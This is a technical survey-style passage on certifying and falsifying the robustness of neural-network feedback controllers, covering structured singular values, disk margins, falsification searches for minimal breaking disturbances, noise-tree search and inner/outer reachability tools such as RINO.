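A change of units improves the bound. If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, replacing M with DMD⁻¹ leaves μ unchanged, because DΔ = ΔD. With entries 1 and 2 in D, the rows of the new matrix are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and its largest singular value gives an upper bound of 2 on μ. The largest magnitude among the real eigenvalues of M gives a lower bound, which is also 2. So μ is exactly 2, and the certified limit and the breaking size are both 0.5.

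Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and in general the two bounds do not meet. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) describes exceptions. The best upper bound of this kind always equals μ if Δ consists of at most three blocks of unrestricted complex numbers, or at most five if the matrix M is real. Such blocks represent unmodelled dynamics, whereas masses and friction coefficients are real numbers, which makes the computation harder. Young and Doyle search for a lower bound by a maximisation that may stop at a local maximum. The result is still a valid lower bound, but the breaking size it gives may not be the smallest.

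Paving can narrow the remaining gap between the two bounds. *mubb_mixed*, a program from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, repeatedly halves the ranges of the real parameters until the bounds differ by no more than 5% or, by default, it has made 100 cuts.

The bounds can be close in practice. In a MathWorks example, a parameter k has a nominal value of 10 and may be off by 40%, and the plant also has some unmodelled dynamics. *robstab* guarantees stability up to 1.5961 times these uncertainties and finds an unstable combination at 1.5993 times, so k is certified from about 3.62 to 16.38. MathWorks then multiplies the ranges by the upper figure, 1.5993, to illustrate the largest safe uncertainty. The correct factor is 1.5961, because the larger range includes the unstable combination.

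Engineers also have to check all frequencies. The Python package *dkpy* (2025) evaluates the upper bound at a list of frequencies, so it can miss a narrow peak of μ between two of them. For models with known equations, *robstab* uses an algorithm that does not depend on such a list.

### Margins without a horizon

These stability margins apply over an unlimited time. In the small loop, the state stays bounded forever only if |a − 0.5| is at most 1, so a must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. This range is much narrower than the four-step range of −1.278 to 2.278. At a = 2.2, the state can reach 0.835 after four steps, which is safe, but 1.42 after five.

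Stability does not imply safety, because a stable pendulum may swing into an obstacle before it settles. To prove safety for an unlimited time, an analyst can look for an invariant region, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. The loop is always safe if this region contains the starting set and does not overlap the unsafe set.

**Disk margins.** A gain margin measures how much the strength of the command can change before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin measures how far the signal can lag. US aviation rules use both. But a loop with large gain and phase margins may still become unstable if gain and phase both change slightly at once. A disk margin covers simultaneous changes by multiplying the command by a complex number (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with magnitude less than α. This symmetric version of the margin covers gains between (2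 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α).

In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler extended this margin to neural networks with linear plants. They enclose each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and check a linear matrix inequality, a condition on matrices that standard solvers can test efficiently. Bisection can then find the largest certified α for a given network. Their proof also covers uncertainties that are nonlinear or change over time.

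A network trained to control a rod on a cart had to satisfy α = 0.353, which covers gains from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase shifts of up to 20 degrees. Its reward was about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee and about 3,000 for networks without a guarantee. The training simulation used a flexible rod, but the proof assumes a rigid one, so the guarantee does not extend to the simulated system.

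**Interval matrices.** *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) considers plants in which every matrix entry lies in its own interval. The test needs only two matrices, one with all entries at the lower ends of their intervals and one with all entries at the upper ends. The test adds the corresponding linear bound on the network to each matrix.

The lower matrix must have no negative entries off the diagonal, so that states that start at or above zero stay there. Larger matrix entries can only make such states grow faster or shrink more slowly, so the upper matrix is the worst case. If the system with the upper matrix settles to zero, so does every system whose matrix lies between the two. The argument holds at each moment separately, so the entries may also change during the run.

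In the three-state example, the plant's entries can vary by 1 in total. The room left at each end can be calculated from the printed numbers. The upper matrix has row sums of −0.32, and raising all nine entries equally keeps the system stable until those sums reach zero, so the upper ends can rise by almost 0.107. The smallest off-diagonal entry of the lower matrix is 1, so the lower ends can fall by 1. A search that moved both ends outward equally would have stopped at 0.107 on each side.

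The test took about 0.00005 seconds. A method based on matrix inequalities took 2.22 seconds on a version of the problem with a delay and found no proof for another version. The faster test applies only to plants with the required signs. Its guarantee is local because it uses bounds on the network that hold while the measured output is between 0 and 4.5. Montazeri and Siami refer to earlier work for the starting states that keep the output in that range.

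In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certify a nonlinear pendulum whose motor torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. This input uncertainty of 0.25 covers every gain from 0.75 to 1.25, whether constant or changing during the run.

The certification uses a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state, much like an energy. The certified region is the set of states where V is at most ρ. The verifier α,β-CROWN checks that no allowed torque error can take the state out of this region or increase V. Bisection then finds the largest ρ that passes this check.

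The table gives the certified area in terms of the pendulum's angle and speed.

| Method | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality, initial controller and V | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, initial controller and V | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, initial controller, trained V | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained controller and V | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. The first two rows use the same controller and V, but the matrix inequality replaces the pendulum's sine function and the motor's torque limit with looser bounds. Training the controller and V increases the area by another 35%. In a separate experiment with an external torque disturbance instead of an uncertain gain, the area grew from 0.16 to 12.5, a factor of 78.

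The search enlarges the set of starting states while the uncertainty stays fixed at 0.25, so 0.25 is certified but may not be the largest certifiable value. A larger uncertainty might be certifiable with a smaller region. The area includes every pendulum state that is in the region for at least one internal state of the controller, so the guarantee depends on how the controller is initialised.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies to a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the checks leave out a small neighbourhood of the upright position. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak use random samples plus a small margin to find the box of states to check. If the samples miss part of the region by more than that margin, the verifier never checks that part. A strict proof would need a box that provably contains the whole region.

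## Searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks the controller

The size of the disturbance in any unsafe run is an upper bound on the true limit ε*, so a smaller disturbance gives a tighter bound. Most falsifiers stop at the first unsafe run they find, however large its disturbance. Finding a small disturbance instead requires minimising its size, subject to the run having negative robustness, meaning it violates the specification.

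The smallest disturbance that breaks the controller can differ from the most likely one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats the search for the most likely failure as a separate task from the search for any failure. If the pushes at different steps are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, the most likely breaking sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-neuron loop, starting at 0.1, the pushes in that sequence are about 0.19, 0.38 and 0.75, and they take the state to the edge of the safe region at the third step. Because ε limits each push separately, this sequence only bounds ε* at about 0.75. The constant push gives a tighter upper bound, since it breaks the loop just above 0.530.

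### Why the two aims conflict

A smaller disturbance usually leaves a larger safety margin, or robustness. The simplest way to account for both size and robustness is to minimise their sum. The table does this for three sizes of the constant push in the two-neuron loop. The lowest number in each of the last three columns marks the push a search would choose.

| Size of push | Robustness | Size + robustness | Size + half the robustness | Size + robustness, counted only if positive |
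|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.950 |
| 0.531 | −0.002 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.531 |
| 1 | −0.881 | 0.119 | 0.559 | 1.000 |

With equal weights, a push of 1 gives the lowest sum because its deep violation outweighs its larger size. After halving the weight on robustness, a push of 0 gives the lowest sum. No weight makes 0.531, the answer we want, the best of the three.

The score in the last column excludes negative robustness, so a deeper violation no longer improves it and 0.531 has the best (lowest) score. The weight must still be large enough, because at half the weight, applying no push would again give the lowest score. One remedy is to raise the weight during the search. *UQ-ACE* (2026) does this for the reverse problem of finding the smallest retuning that makes a failing controller pass.

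### The two-layer search

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the simulated car that must drive between two boundaries, published a search method in 2024 that separates the two aims. It looks for the smallest change in a simulator's parameters that allows an unsafe run.

1. The outer layer proposes a batch of deviations from the nominal parameter values.
2. For each deviation, the program sets up a simulator with the changed parameters.
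3. The inner layer runs an ordinary falsifier on that simulator and returns the lowest robustness it finds.
4. The program scores the deviation by whether it causes a violation and how far it is from the nominal values.
5. The program keeps the best violation so far, and the outer layer uses the scores to propose the next batch.

Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution to fit the best ones. It needs no gradients, so the simulator and the network can be black boxes.

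Robustness alone sometimes gives the outer layer little guidance, so a second version of the search also compares the worst run under each deviation with the worst run under nominal conditions. It treats each run as one long vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way. The reasoning is that a trained controller overfits to its simulator, so a worst run that looks very different from the nominal one suggests a violation is near.

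In the car example, the nominal settings are 20 for steering and 0.5 for speed. One deviation changes them to 16.566 and 0.409, and another to 15.136 and 0.447. Neither breaks the controller. They are about equally promising by distance from nominal (0.190 and 0.184) and lowest robustness value (0.130 and 0.125), but their similarities of 0.900 and 0.995 direct the search towards the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on six systems. For comparison, they gave existing falsifiers a single objective that adds distance to robustness. Each method ran three times per system, with 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer versions divided these into 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. The table shows the distance of the smallest violation found.

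| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank (WTK) | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

For CarCircle, the one-layer search gave an upper bound more than twice the best value. Plots of the tested deviations show that, with the added objective, the one-layer search missed small deviations that only just violated the specification.

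The similarity measure made the result worse for cruise control and the water tank. In cruise control, the search found 110 violations with it and 43 without it, but the 110 were farther from nominal on average. The number of violations is generally a poor guide to how small a disturbance the search has found. In the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 violations, compared with 54 and 45 for the others, but did not find the smallest. With only three runs per system, differences as small as 0.003 may be due to chance.

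Every violation gives a valid upper bound on the smallest deviation that breaks the controller, so the lowest figure in each row is the one to use. It may still be too high, because the inner layer can miss an unsafe run at a smaller deviation. The distances are relative to the parameter ranges. The printed car settings imply ranges of about 30 for steering and 0.6 for speed, so a distance of 0.156 could be a 23% change in the steering setting alone.

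No falsifier from 2025 or 2026 appears to have the same aim. Newer tools are mostly designed to find any violation with less effort. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) minimises the number of queries to the network. The annual falsification competition reports how often each tool succeeds in ten trials and how many simulations it needs (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). An analyst can still use such tools to find small disturbances by repeating the search with smaller and smaller allowed ranges.

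### Disturbances that change during a run

A disturbance that can change at any moment has infinitely many possible shapes, whereas a parameter deviation is just a few numbers. Falsifiers usually describe the disturbance with a limited number of control points and either hold the value constant between them or interpolate. In one competition problem, a neural network controls a steam condenser while the steam flow varies between 3.99 and 4.01. One version of the problem divides the 35-second signal into 20 constant segments, so the search covers 20 numbers.

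With too few control points, a falsifier can miss the worst disturbance. The loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k) has a true limit of ε = 0.1 over ten steps. If the falsifier uses five control points instead of ten and holds each value of w for two steps, the state moves to w and then back to 0. Such a signal breaks the loop only if ε exceeds 1, so the resulting upper bound is ten times too high.

The signal format also affects how often a search finds a violation. One requirement in the competition is that a car's automatic transmission must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random search found a violation in all ten trials with piecewise constant signals, but only once in the version where participants choose the shape of the signal.

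**Worst-case rules.** Trying mainly extreme values reduces the search. In a linear closed loop, extreme values are enough to find the worst case, because each state variable is a weighted sum of the disturbances plus a fixed term, and the sum is largest when every disturbance is at one of its limits. The tool FalCAuN tries only throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325. It made the simulated car exceed its speed limit of 120 in all ten trials, while random search failed in all ten. With a neural network in the loop, however, an intermediate value may be the worst. The rule in the aircraft benchmark always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and it may also miss the worst case because that choice may trigger stronger avoidance advice later.

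**Gradient search.** Gradients show which way to push at each moment. In the two-neuron loop,

x(4) = x(0)/16 + w(0)/8 + w(1)/4 + w(2)/2 + w(3)

All the weights are positive, which is why the constant push works best there. In the loop with −x(k), they alternate in sign.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, apply the same principle to larger systems. Their method simulates a run and finds both the moment when the system comes closest to a violation and the nearest violating state. It then works backwards through a linearised model of the closed loop to calculate how changing the disturbance at each earlier moment would change the distance to that state. The method shifts the whole disturbance signal to reduce this distance, clips it to the allowed limits and simulates again. It takes larger steps after an improvement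 and smaller ones otherwise.

On the steam condenser, this method started from three different constant signals and came within 0.0004 of a violation each time, but it got stuck in local minima, where no small change to the signal helps. On their own, random search and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum, each failed in all 50 trials of about 600 simulations. With the gradient steps added, both found a violation in all 50 trials, after an average of 87 and 62 simulations respectively. The gradient method requires smooth activation functions, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks.

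The starting state may need its own search. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a network to predict how to move the starting state so that a later state gets closer to an unsafe target. Because prediction errors add up, the method runs a new simulation every few moves. In one example, correcting after every fourth move took 7 simulations instead of 23.

**Evolutionary search and language models.** When gradients are unavailable, CMA-ES can search over the control points, as it does in the competition tool ForeSee. GLLMPro instead uses a language model to propose inputs, and it broke the car's speed limit on the first simulation in all ten trials. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' system, which uses clues such as signal names, also typically succeeds on the first simulation for six specifications. A first guess of full throttle finds a violation quickly but gives little information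 about the smallest input that would cause one.

**Learned adversaries.** A neural network can learn to choose each disturbance based on the current state, instead of fixing the whole signal in advance. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Pinto and colleagues trained such an adversary alongside a controller in 2017 to make the controller more robust. The competition tool CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and found a speed limit violation in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) trains a disturbance network on states and commands from many different controllers to approximate the worst response to any of them.

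Other methods compute the disturbance without training an adversary. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) uses a sampling-based planner, and *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) derives disturbances from a known plant model when the controller is unknown. None of these approaches is guaranteed to find the worst disturbance, but any recorded sequence that stays within the allowed limits and makes the run unsafe is a valid counterexample, regardless of how it was found.

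### Shrinking a breaking disturbance

Suppose a falsifier with a limit of 0.9 breaks the two-neuron loop from x = 0.1 with pushes of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The state reaches 1.025 at the second step. The largest push is 0.8, so this run already lowers the upper bound from 0.9 to 0.8.

The analyst can then multiply all four pushes by the same factor and use bisection to find the smallest factor that still makes the run unsafe. At 0.737 the run is still unsafe, now at the fourth step, and its largest push is about 0.590. The disturbance's size is its largest push, so the analyst can also raise the first and third pushes to 0.590 without increasing the size. This makes the push constant, and scaling it down lowers the bound to just above the true limit of 0.530.

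The analyst can repeat the search in an outer loop, each time setting a new limit slightly below the current largest push, clipping the signal to that limit and restarting from the clipped signal. Each time the search finds a disturbance within the new limit that still breaks the controller, the bound drops. The search ends when repeated attempts fail or time runs out. If size is measured by the sum of squares instead of the largest push, raising the smaller pushes also increases the disturbance's size.

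When a parameter deviation breaks the controller, bisection can search for a smaller one along the straight line from the nominal values to the breaking values. The line may pass through several safe and unsafe stretches, so the result may not be the violation nearest the nominal values, even on that line. If the simulator adds random noise, the analyst also has to record the noise as part of the counterexample.

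### Making a counterexample rigorous

Shrinking a disturbance brings the run close to the edge of the unsafe set, where numerical errors can change whether it counts as a violation. In another experiment by Yaghoubi and Fainekos, the violating run had a robustness of −0.00000077. Simulators with common settings can easily make larger errors.

Sasaki and colleagues define the discrete-time versions of their benchmarks with Euler's method, which moves the state in a straight line during each time step. A run may therefore be unsafe in the discrete model and safe in the continuous one. For example, suppose a weight on a frictionless spring swings between −1 and 1 with a period of 2π seconds. Euler's method adds a little energy at every step, so with steps of 0.1 seconds the computed swing grows to about 1.6 within ten seconds. If positions beyond 1.2 are unsafe, the simulation shows a violation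 that the spring never produces.

Validated simulation removes this doubt by replacing each computed state with a small set that provably contains the true state. A reachability tool starts from a single state with a single disturbance signal, adds a bound on the integration error at every step, and rounds all interval endpoints outwards. If the whole set lies inside the unsafe region at some moment, the true run is unsafe.

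The set starts as a point, so it often stays narrow and the computation is fast. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to confirm that the "more robust" double pendulum leaves its safe region within 18 control periods. If the set only partly overlaps the unsafe region, the result is undecided. The analyst can then compute the set more precisely or use a slightly larger disturbance, and the larger disturbance gives a slightly higher but still rigorous bound.

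Mistakes can also arise when one program passes a counterexample to another. Khandait and colleagues simulate the reported inputs again with an independent checker. In 2026 it rejected some throttle angles of exactly 61.2 degrees, which the problem does not allow. The file format had rounded them up from slightly smaller values. The checker also failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's violations, because that tool ignores part of what happens between its sampling times. To avoid such problems, an analyst can round the disturbance before measuring its size and simulating it.

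### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search changes neither the certified limit nor the smallest disturbance known to break the controller. It can also be misleading, as with the steam condenser. None of the tools with results for it in the 2026 competition found a violation, although most could use up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Yaghoubi and Fainekos had found violations of the same requirement in 2018 with fewer than 90 simulations on average.

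If N independent random tests are all safe, the probability of an unsafe run is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 0.2% for 1,500 runs. As with scenario optimisation, this bound applies only to disturbances drawn in the same way, and it does not prove that every disturbance up to size ε is safe.

More elaborate estimates need the same caution. Part-X, a method in the competition, estimates the share of possible inputs that violate a requirement. For a requirement on second gear, it found violations in all ten trials, yet the reported upper bound on that share is 0.

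An analyst can learn more from a failed search by testing the falsifier on a known failure. Suppose the falsifier finds no violations in 5,000 simulations at disturbance size 0.5. If it quickly rediscovers a known violation at 0.6, the failed search is some evidence that violations at 0.5 are rarer than at 0.6 or do not exist. If it misses the known violation too, the failed search provides almost no evidence about 0.5.

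## Methods that prove both safety and failure

In the methods described so far, the certified limit usually comes from a reachability tool and the smallest disturbance that causes failure comes from a separate falsifier. Two kinds of method can produce both from the same computation. One searches a tree of all the runs that sensor noise can cause, and applies to controllers that choose from a short list of actions. The other computes both an inner approximation and an over-approximation of the reachable set.

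### A tree of noisy runs

Some neural network controllers choose among a few fixed actions, such as "push left" and "push right". The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. If the sensors are off by δ, the controller reacts to x + δ, but the plant still moves from its true state x. The noise therefore affects the run only if it changes the chosen action. From a given starting state, a controller with m actions can produce at most mᴺ different runs in N steps, however many values the noise can take.

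These runs form a tree with one branch per action at every state. Each branch is labeled with the smallest noise level that makes the controller choose that action in that state, which is zero for the action it would choose anyway. The size of a noise sequence is its largest value at any step, so the smallest noise that produces a given run is the largest label along its branches.

Suppose a controller moves an object one unit to the left if its observed position is above 0, and one unit to the right otherwise. The object starts at 0.3 and must stay within 2 units of zero for three steps. To reverse the controller's choice, the noise must move the observed position across zero, so it must be at least as large as the object's distance from zero.

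The search always opens the cheapest branch it has not yet opened:

| Noise needed | New positions reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7, then back to 0.3 | safe |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | safe |
| 0.7 | −1.7 | safe |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | unsafe |

The first unsafe run moves right twice, which requires noise of 0.3 and 1.3. The other moves left three times, which requires noise of 1.7. The smallest noise that can cause a failure is therefore 1.3.

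No unsafe run has a lower cost than the first one the search finds. If one did, all its branches would have lower costs than the highest-cost branch of the run found, so the search would have opened them earlier and stopped at that run.

A search that stops early still gives a certified lower bound on the noise that can make the loop unsafe. Any unsafe run it has not found must pass through an unopened branch, so that run requires at least as much noise as the unopened branch that requires the least. In the example, once the search has opened every branch that requires noise of up to 0.3, the remaining branches all require at least 0.7. The loop is therefore safe for any noise below 0.7.

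### Finding the price of a branch

For a real network, the verifier nnenum is combined with bisection to find the smallest noise size that can lead to a given action in a given state. For each noise size tried, nnenum either proves that no observation within that distance leads to the action, or returns one that does. Bisection continues until the smallest noise size is known to within 0.01% of each sensor's range.

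nnenum has proved that noise at the lower end of the final bracket cannot cause the action, and it has returned an observation that causes it at the upper end. Combining these observations along a run gives the complete noise sequence that makes the controller fail. Since the search finds the smallest noise that causes each action to within 0.01% of the sensor range, the certified limit and the noise that causes failure from the starting state also differ by at most 0.01% of that range.

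The search needs only a simulator that returns the next state for each action, not equations for the plant, and its guarantee applies to that simulator.

### Results on simulated systems

In Cart Pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The search looked at runs of up to 15 steps and found that the smallest breaking noise was 1.6% of the sensor ranges. For comparison, three existing attack methods each made 50 attempts at every noise level:

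| Method | First success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| MDP Attack | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The MDP Attack trains a second network to disturb the observations. The Critical Point Attack uses a prediction model to choose which steps to disturb, and the Strategic Attack disturbs the observations only when the controller strongly prefers one action. The last two methods alone would have overestimated the smallest noise that causes failure by a factor of eight or nine. The MDP Attack came very close to the minimum, but its results alone could not have shown this. It also disturbed all 15 steps, while the tree search found unsafe runs with noise at only six.

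Another test used ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. The search ran backwards from a collision, because there are far fewer collision states than possible starting states. It traced each state back to the earlier states and advice that could have led there, and stopped when it reached a state that counted as safe. The smallest noise that led to a collision was 0.63% of the sensor ranges, or about 2.3 degrees for an angle that covers a full circle. With noise only in the bearing to the other aircraft, the smallest was 1.38%, or 4.96 degrees.

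In a third system, an aircraft has to join another in formation without coming within 150 feet of it. Across 16 starting points, the smallest noise that caused a collision was 7.1%, equivalent to a position error of less than 100 feet.

### Limits of the tree search

The method covers sensor noise but not disturbances of the plant. A gust of wind, for example, can move the state itself to infinitely many places, so the runs no longer form a finite tree.

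The proof also covers only one starting state, or one collision state if the search runs backwards. For ACAS Xu, an outer loop chose which collision states to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results to pick the next candidate. It took about 110 searches to get near the minimum, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. However, it often settled on a collision that needed 0.65% noise, because the required noise changes abruptly around the collision that needed the least. The figure of 0.63% is an upper bound on the true limit for all collisions, since an untried collision state may need less noise.

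The 1.6% for Cart Pole holds for 15 steps, and a longer run may fail with less noise. Over 15 steps, two actions allow 32,768 possible runs and 16 actions allow about 10¹⁸, so the search is practical only if it finds an unsafe run before exploring too many branches.

The original formation controller could set its rudder and throttle to any value in a range, but the experimenters trained a version with four settings for each so that they could apply the tree search. When they fed the unsafe observations to the original controller, the aircraft came close to the 150-foot limit, but no run ended in a collision. A noise level that makes the simplified controller fail therefore may not make the original fail.

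### An inner approximation in one dimension

Inner approximations can handle continuous commands and plant disturbances. In *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, Goubault and Putot explain the basic idea with the function f(x) = x² − x for x between 2 and 3. At the centre, f(2.5) = 3.75. The slope, 2x − 1, lies between 3 and 5 over the interval.

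By the mean-value theorem, the change in f between two points equals their distance times the slope at some point between them. Each end is 0.5 from the centre, so f changes by at least 1.5 and at most 2.5 from the centre to either end. Since f is continuous, the minimum change implies that it takes every value from 2.25 to 5.25, which is the inner approximation. The maximum change implies that it takes no value outside 1.25 to 6.25, which is the over-approximation. The true range is 2 to 6.

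The same calculation can bound a disturbance limit from both sides. Suppose a disturbance w between −ε and ε moves the state to 3w + w², and states above 1 are unsafe. The state is 0 without a disturbance, and its slope with respect to w lies between 3 − 2ε and 3 + 2ε. For ε up to 1.5, the highest reachable state is therefore between 3ε − 2ε² and 3ε + 2ε².

| ε | Inner set reaches | True maximum | Over-approximation reaches | Conclusion |
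|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.875 | safe |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.52 | undecided |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.52 | unsafe |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 5.04 | 6.48 | undecided |

The true disturbance limit is 0.303. The over-approximation certifies disturbances up to 0.281, and the inner set proves a violation for any size just above 0.5.

The last row shows that a proof of failure can disappear as ε grows, because the slope varies more over a larger range. In this example, the inner set proves a violation only for ε between 0.5 and 1. The proof at 0.6 also proves failure at 1.2, because the larger disturbance set contains the smaller one, but a search that tested only 1.2 would miss the failure.

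Using only part of the disturbance range can tighten the upper bound, because one disturbance is enough to make the loop fail. For w between 0.25 and 0.35, the state is 0.99 at the centre of the range and the slope is at least 3.5, so the state reaches at least 1.165. This lowers the upper bound to 0.35. A single simulation with w = 0.31 would lower it further, because the state ends at 1.026. An inner set is most useful when nobody knows which disturbance to simulate.

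### RINO

*RINO* (Goubault and Putot) applies this method to closed loops with neural network controllers. Here the function gives the state at time t from the starting state and any disturbances. Its slopes show how strongly each input affects the later state, and they follow their own differential equations. RINO uses Taylor expansions in time and zonotopes to enclose one central run and all the slopes, then combines these enclosures into an inner and an outer interval for each state variable. The network must have smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid or tanh, so RINO does not support ReLU networks.

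One example is the benchmark B1, which has two state variables and a sigmoid network with three layers of 20 neurons. The first variable starts between 0.8 and 0.9 and must never exceed 1. The over-approximation goes above 1, which on its own could be a false alarm. The inner approximation also goes above 1, which proves that at least one allowed starting state leads to a violation.

All of RINO's published experiments with neural networks vary only the starting state, so none of them gives a breaking disturbance size.

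A disturbance that changes during the run is easier to handle in an inner approximation than in an over-approximation, which must cover every allowed signal. For the inner approximation, the tool can ignore signals that change within a time step, because leaving them out can only make the inner set smaller.

The slopes can take far longer to compute than the over-approximation alone. Goubault and Putot tested a prototype on a quadrotor model with 14 variables and no neural network in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (2019). Computing the over-approximation took 6.3 seconds, while computing both the over-approximation and the under-approximation took 996 seconds.

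### Reachable for some disturbance or for every disturbance

To prove that a disturbance size makes the loop unsafe, it is enough to show that some allowed disturbance leads to an unsafe state. Goubault and Putot's method can also compute the states that the loop can reach under every allowed disturbance, if the starting state can depend on the disturbance.

The two sets can be very different. In an example from Goubault and Putot, with the disturbance shifted to centre it on zero, the state after one step is u² − 5 − 2w. The starting value u lies between 2 and 3, and the disturbance w lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

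| States reachable | Exact range | Inner approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| For some disturbance | −2 to 5 | −1.75 to 4.25 | −2.75 to 5.25 |
| For every disturbance | 0 to 3 | 0.25 to 2.25 | −0.75 to 3.25 |

Without a disturbance, the state lies between −1 and 4, so the system is safe if only states above 4.1 are unsafe. The inner approximation in the first row proves that a disturbance can push the state above 4.1. The sets in the second row do not reach 4.1, so an analyst who used them would miss the violation.

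The second kind of set cannot give a breaking size above zero. It contains only states that the loop can reach under every allowed disturbance, and those disturbances normally include w = 0. If one of these states is unsafe, the controller already fails in the undisturbed model and the true limit is 0.

Sets of the second kind do not prove safety either. Goubault and Putot study a car that a simple controller drives towards a target at position 1. The controller's first gain lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and its second between 2.95 and 3.05. As an exercise, they call the car unsafe if it reaches 0.95 within four seconds. Their over-approximation of the states reachable for every pair of gains stays below 0.95, and they conclude that some pair of gains keeps the car safe. This does not follow, because different gains can take the car to different unsafe positions at the same moment, and the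 set then contains none of those positions. Solving the printed equations shows that this happens here. Even with the slowest gains, 1.95 and 3.05, a car that starts at 0.1 with a speed of 0.1 reaches 0.961 after four seconds, so no allowed pair of gains is safe.

### Where inner sets come out empty

An inner approximation can be empty even though the loop does reach some states. If the slope might be zero, the mean-value theorem does not guarantee any change in the function. Uncertainty in the central value also shrinks the inner set from both sides. For example, if the central value lies somewhere between 3 and 4 and the function changes by at least 0.4 in each direction, no value is certain to be in the range.

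Goubault and Putot tested 14 combinations of plant and network. RINO found an inner interval at the final time for every state variable in only one combination, and for no state variable in five. The table shows some of the results, with the width of each inner interval as a share of the over-approximation's width.

| System | Variables with an inner interval | Share of the over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
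| Mountain car, discrete time | 2 of 2 | 50–51% |
| Cruise control | 4 of 6 | 74–100% |
| Cart with rotating weight, tanh | 2 of 4 | 49–70% |
| B4, tanh | 1 of 3 | 58% |
| B3, tanh | 1 of 2 | 31% |
| B1, sigmoid | 1 of 2 | 25% |
| B1, tanh | 0 of 2 | – |
| B5, tanh | 0 of 3 | – |

The cruise-control result is weaker than it looks because the three variables whose inner and outer intervals match describe the car in front, which the neural network does not control. For the controlled car, RINO found an inner interval for the position but not for the speed or acceleration.

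Shorter time steps require more computation but can give worse results. When Goubault and Putot reduced the time step for the sigmoid version of B1 from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds, the over-approximation of the first variable became almost twice as wide, and that variable's inner interval disappeared. Shorter steps make the Taylor expansions more accurate, but the tool also has to simplify its sets more often.

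Inner intervals for separate coordinates may not be enough to prove failure when the unsafe set involves several variables, because the loop may not reach every point in the box they form. For example, states along the box's diagonal cover the full range of each coordinate but leave most of the box empty.

To obtain a joint inner set, Goubault and Putot assign each uncertain input to one output. They can choose the input's value to reach a given value of that output, but must allow for every value of the input when considering the other outputs. In an example with two inputs and two outputs, each output separately covers at least −0.68 to 0.68, and the joint box covers −0.64 to 0.64. If the assignments are swapped, the joint set is empty. In B1, the reachable states eventually lie almost on a curve, which leaves little room for a box of any orientation.

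### Inner approximations since 2025

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a target to approximate two sets of states. The first contains the states from which some disturbance leads to the target, and the second contains those from which every disturbance does. The paper uses an outer approximation of the first set to prove that a control loop avoids unsafe states, and an inner approximation of the second to prove that it reaches a goal.

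To compute the inner approximation, the method first encloses the set in a box. The most successful version samples points in this box, keeps those that are certain to reach the target, and finds the largest box that fits inside their convex hull. The samples don't prove that the points between them reach the target, so a forward reachability query has to confirm this for the whole box. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also looks for a large subset of the outer box and checks it forwards.

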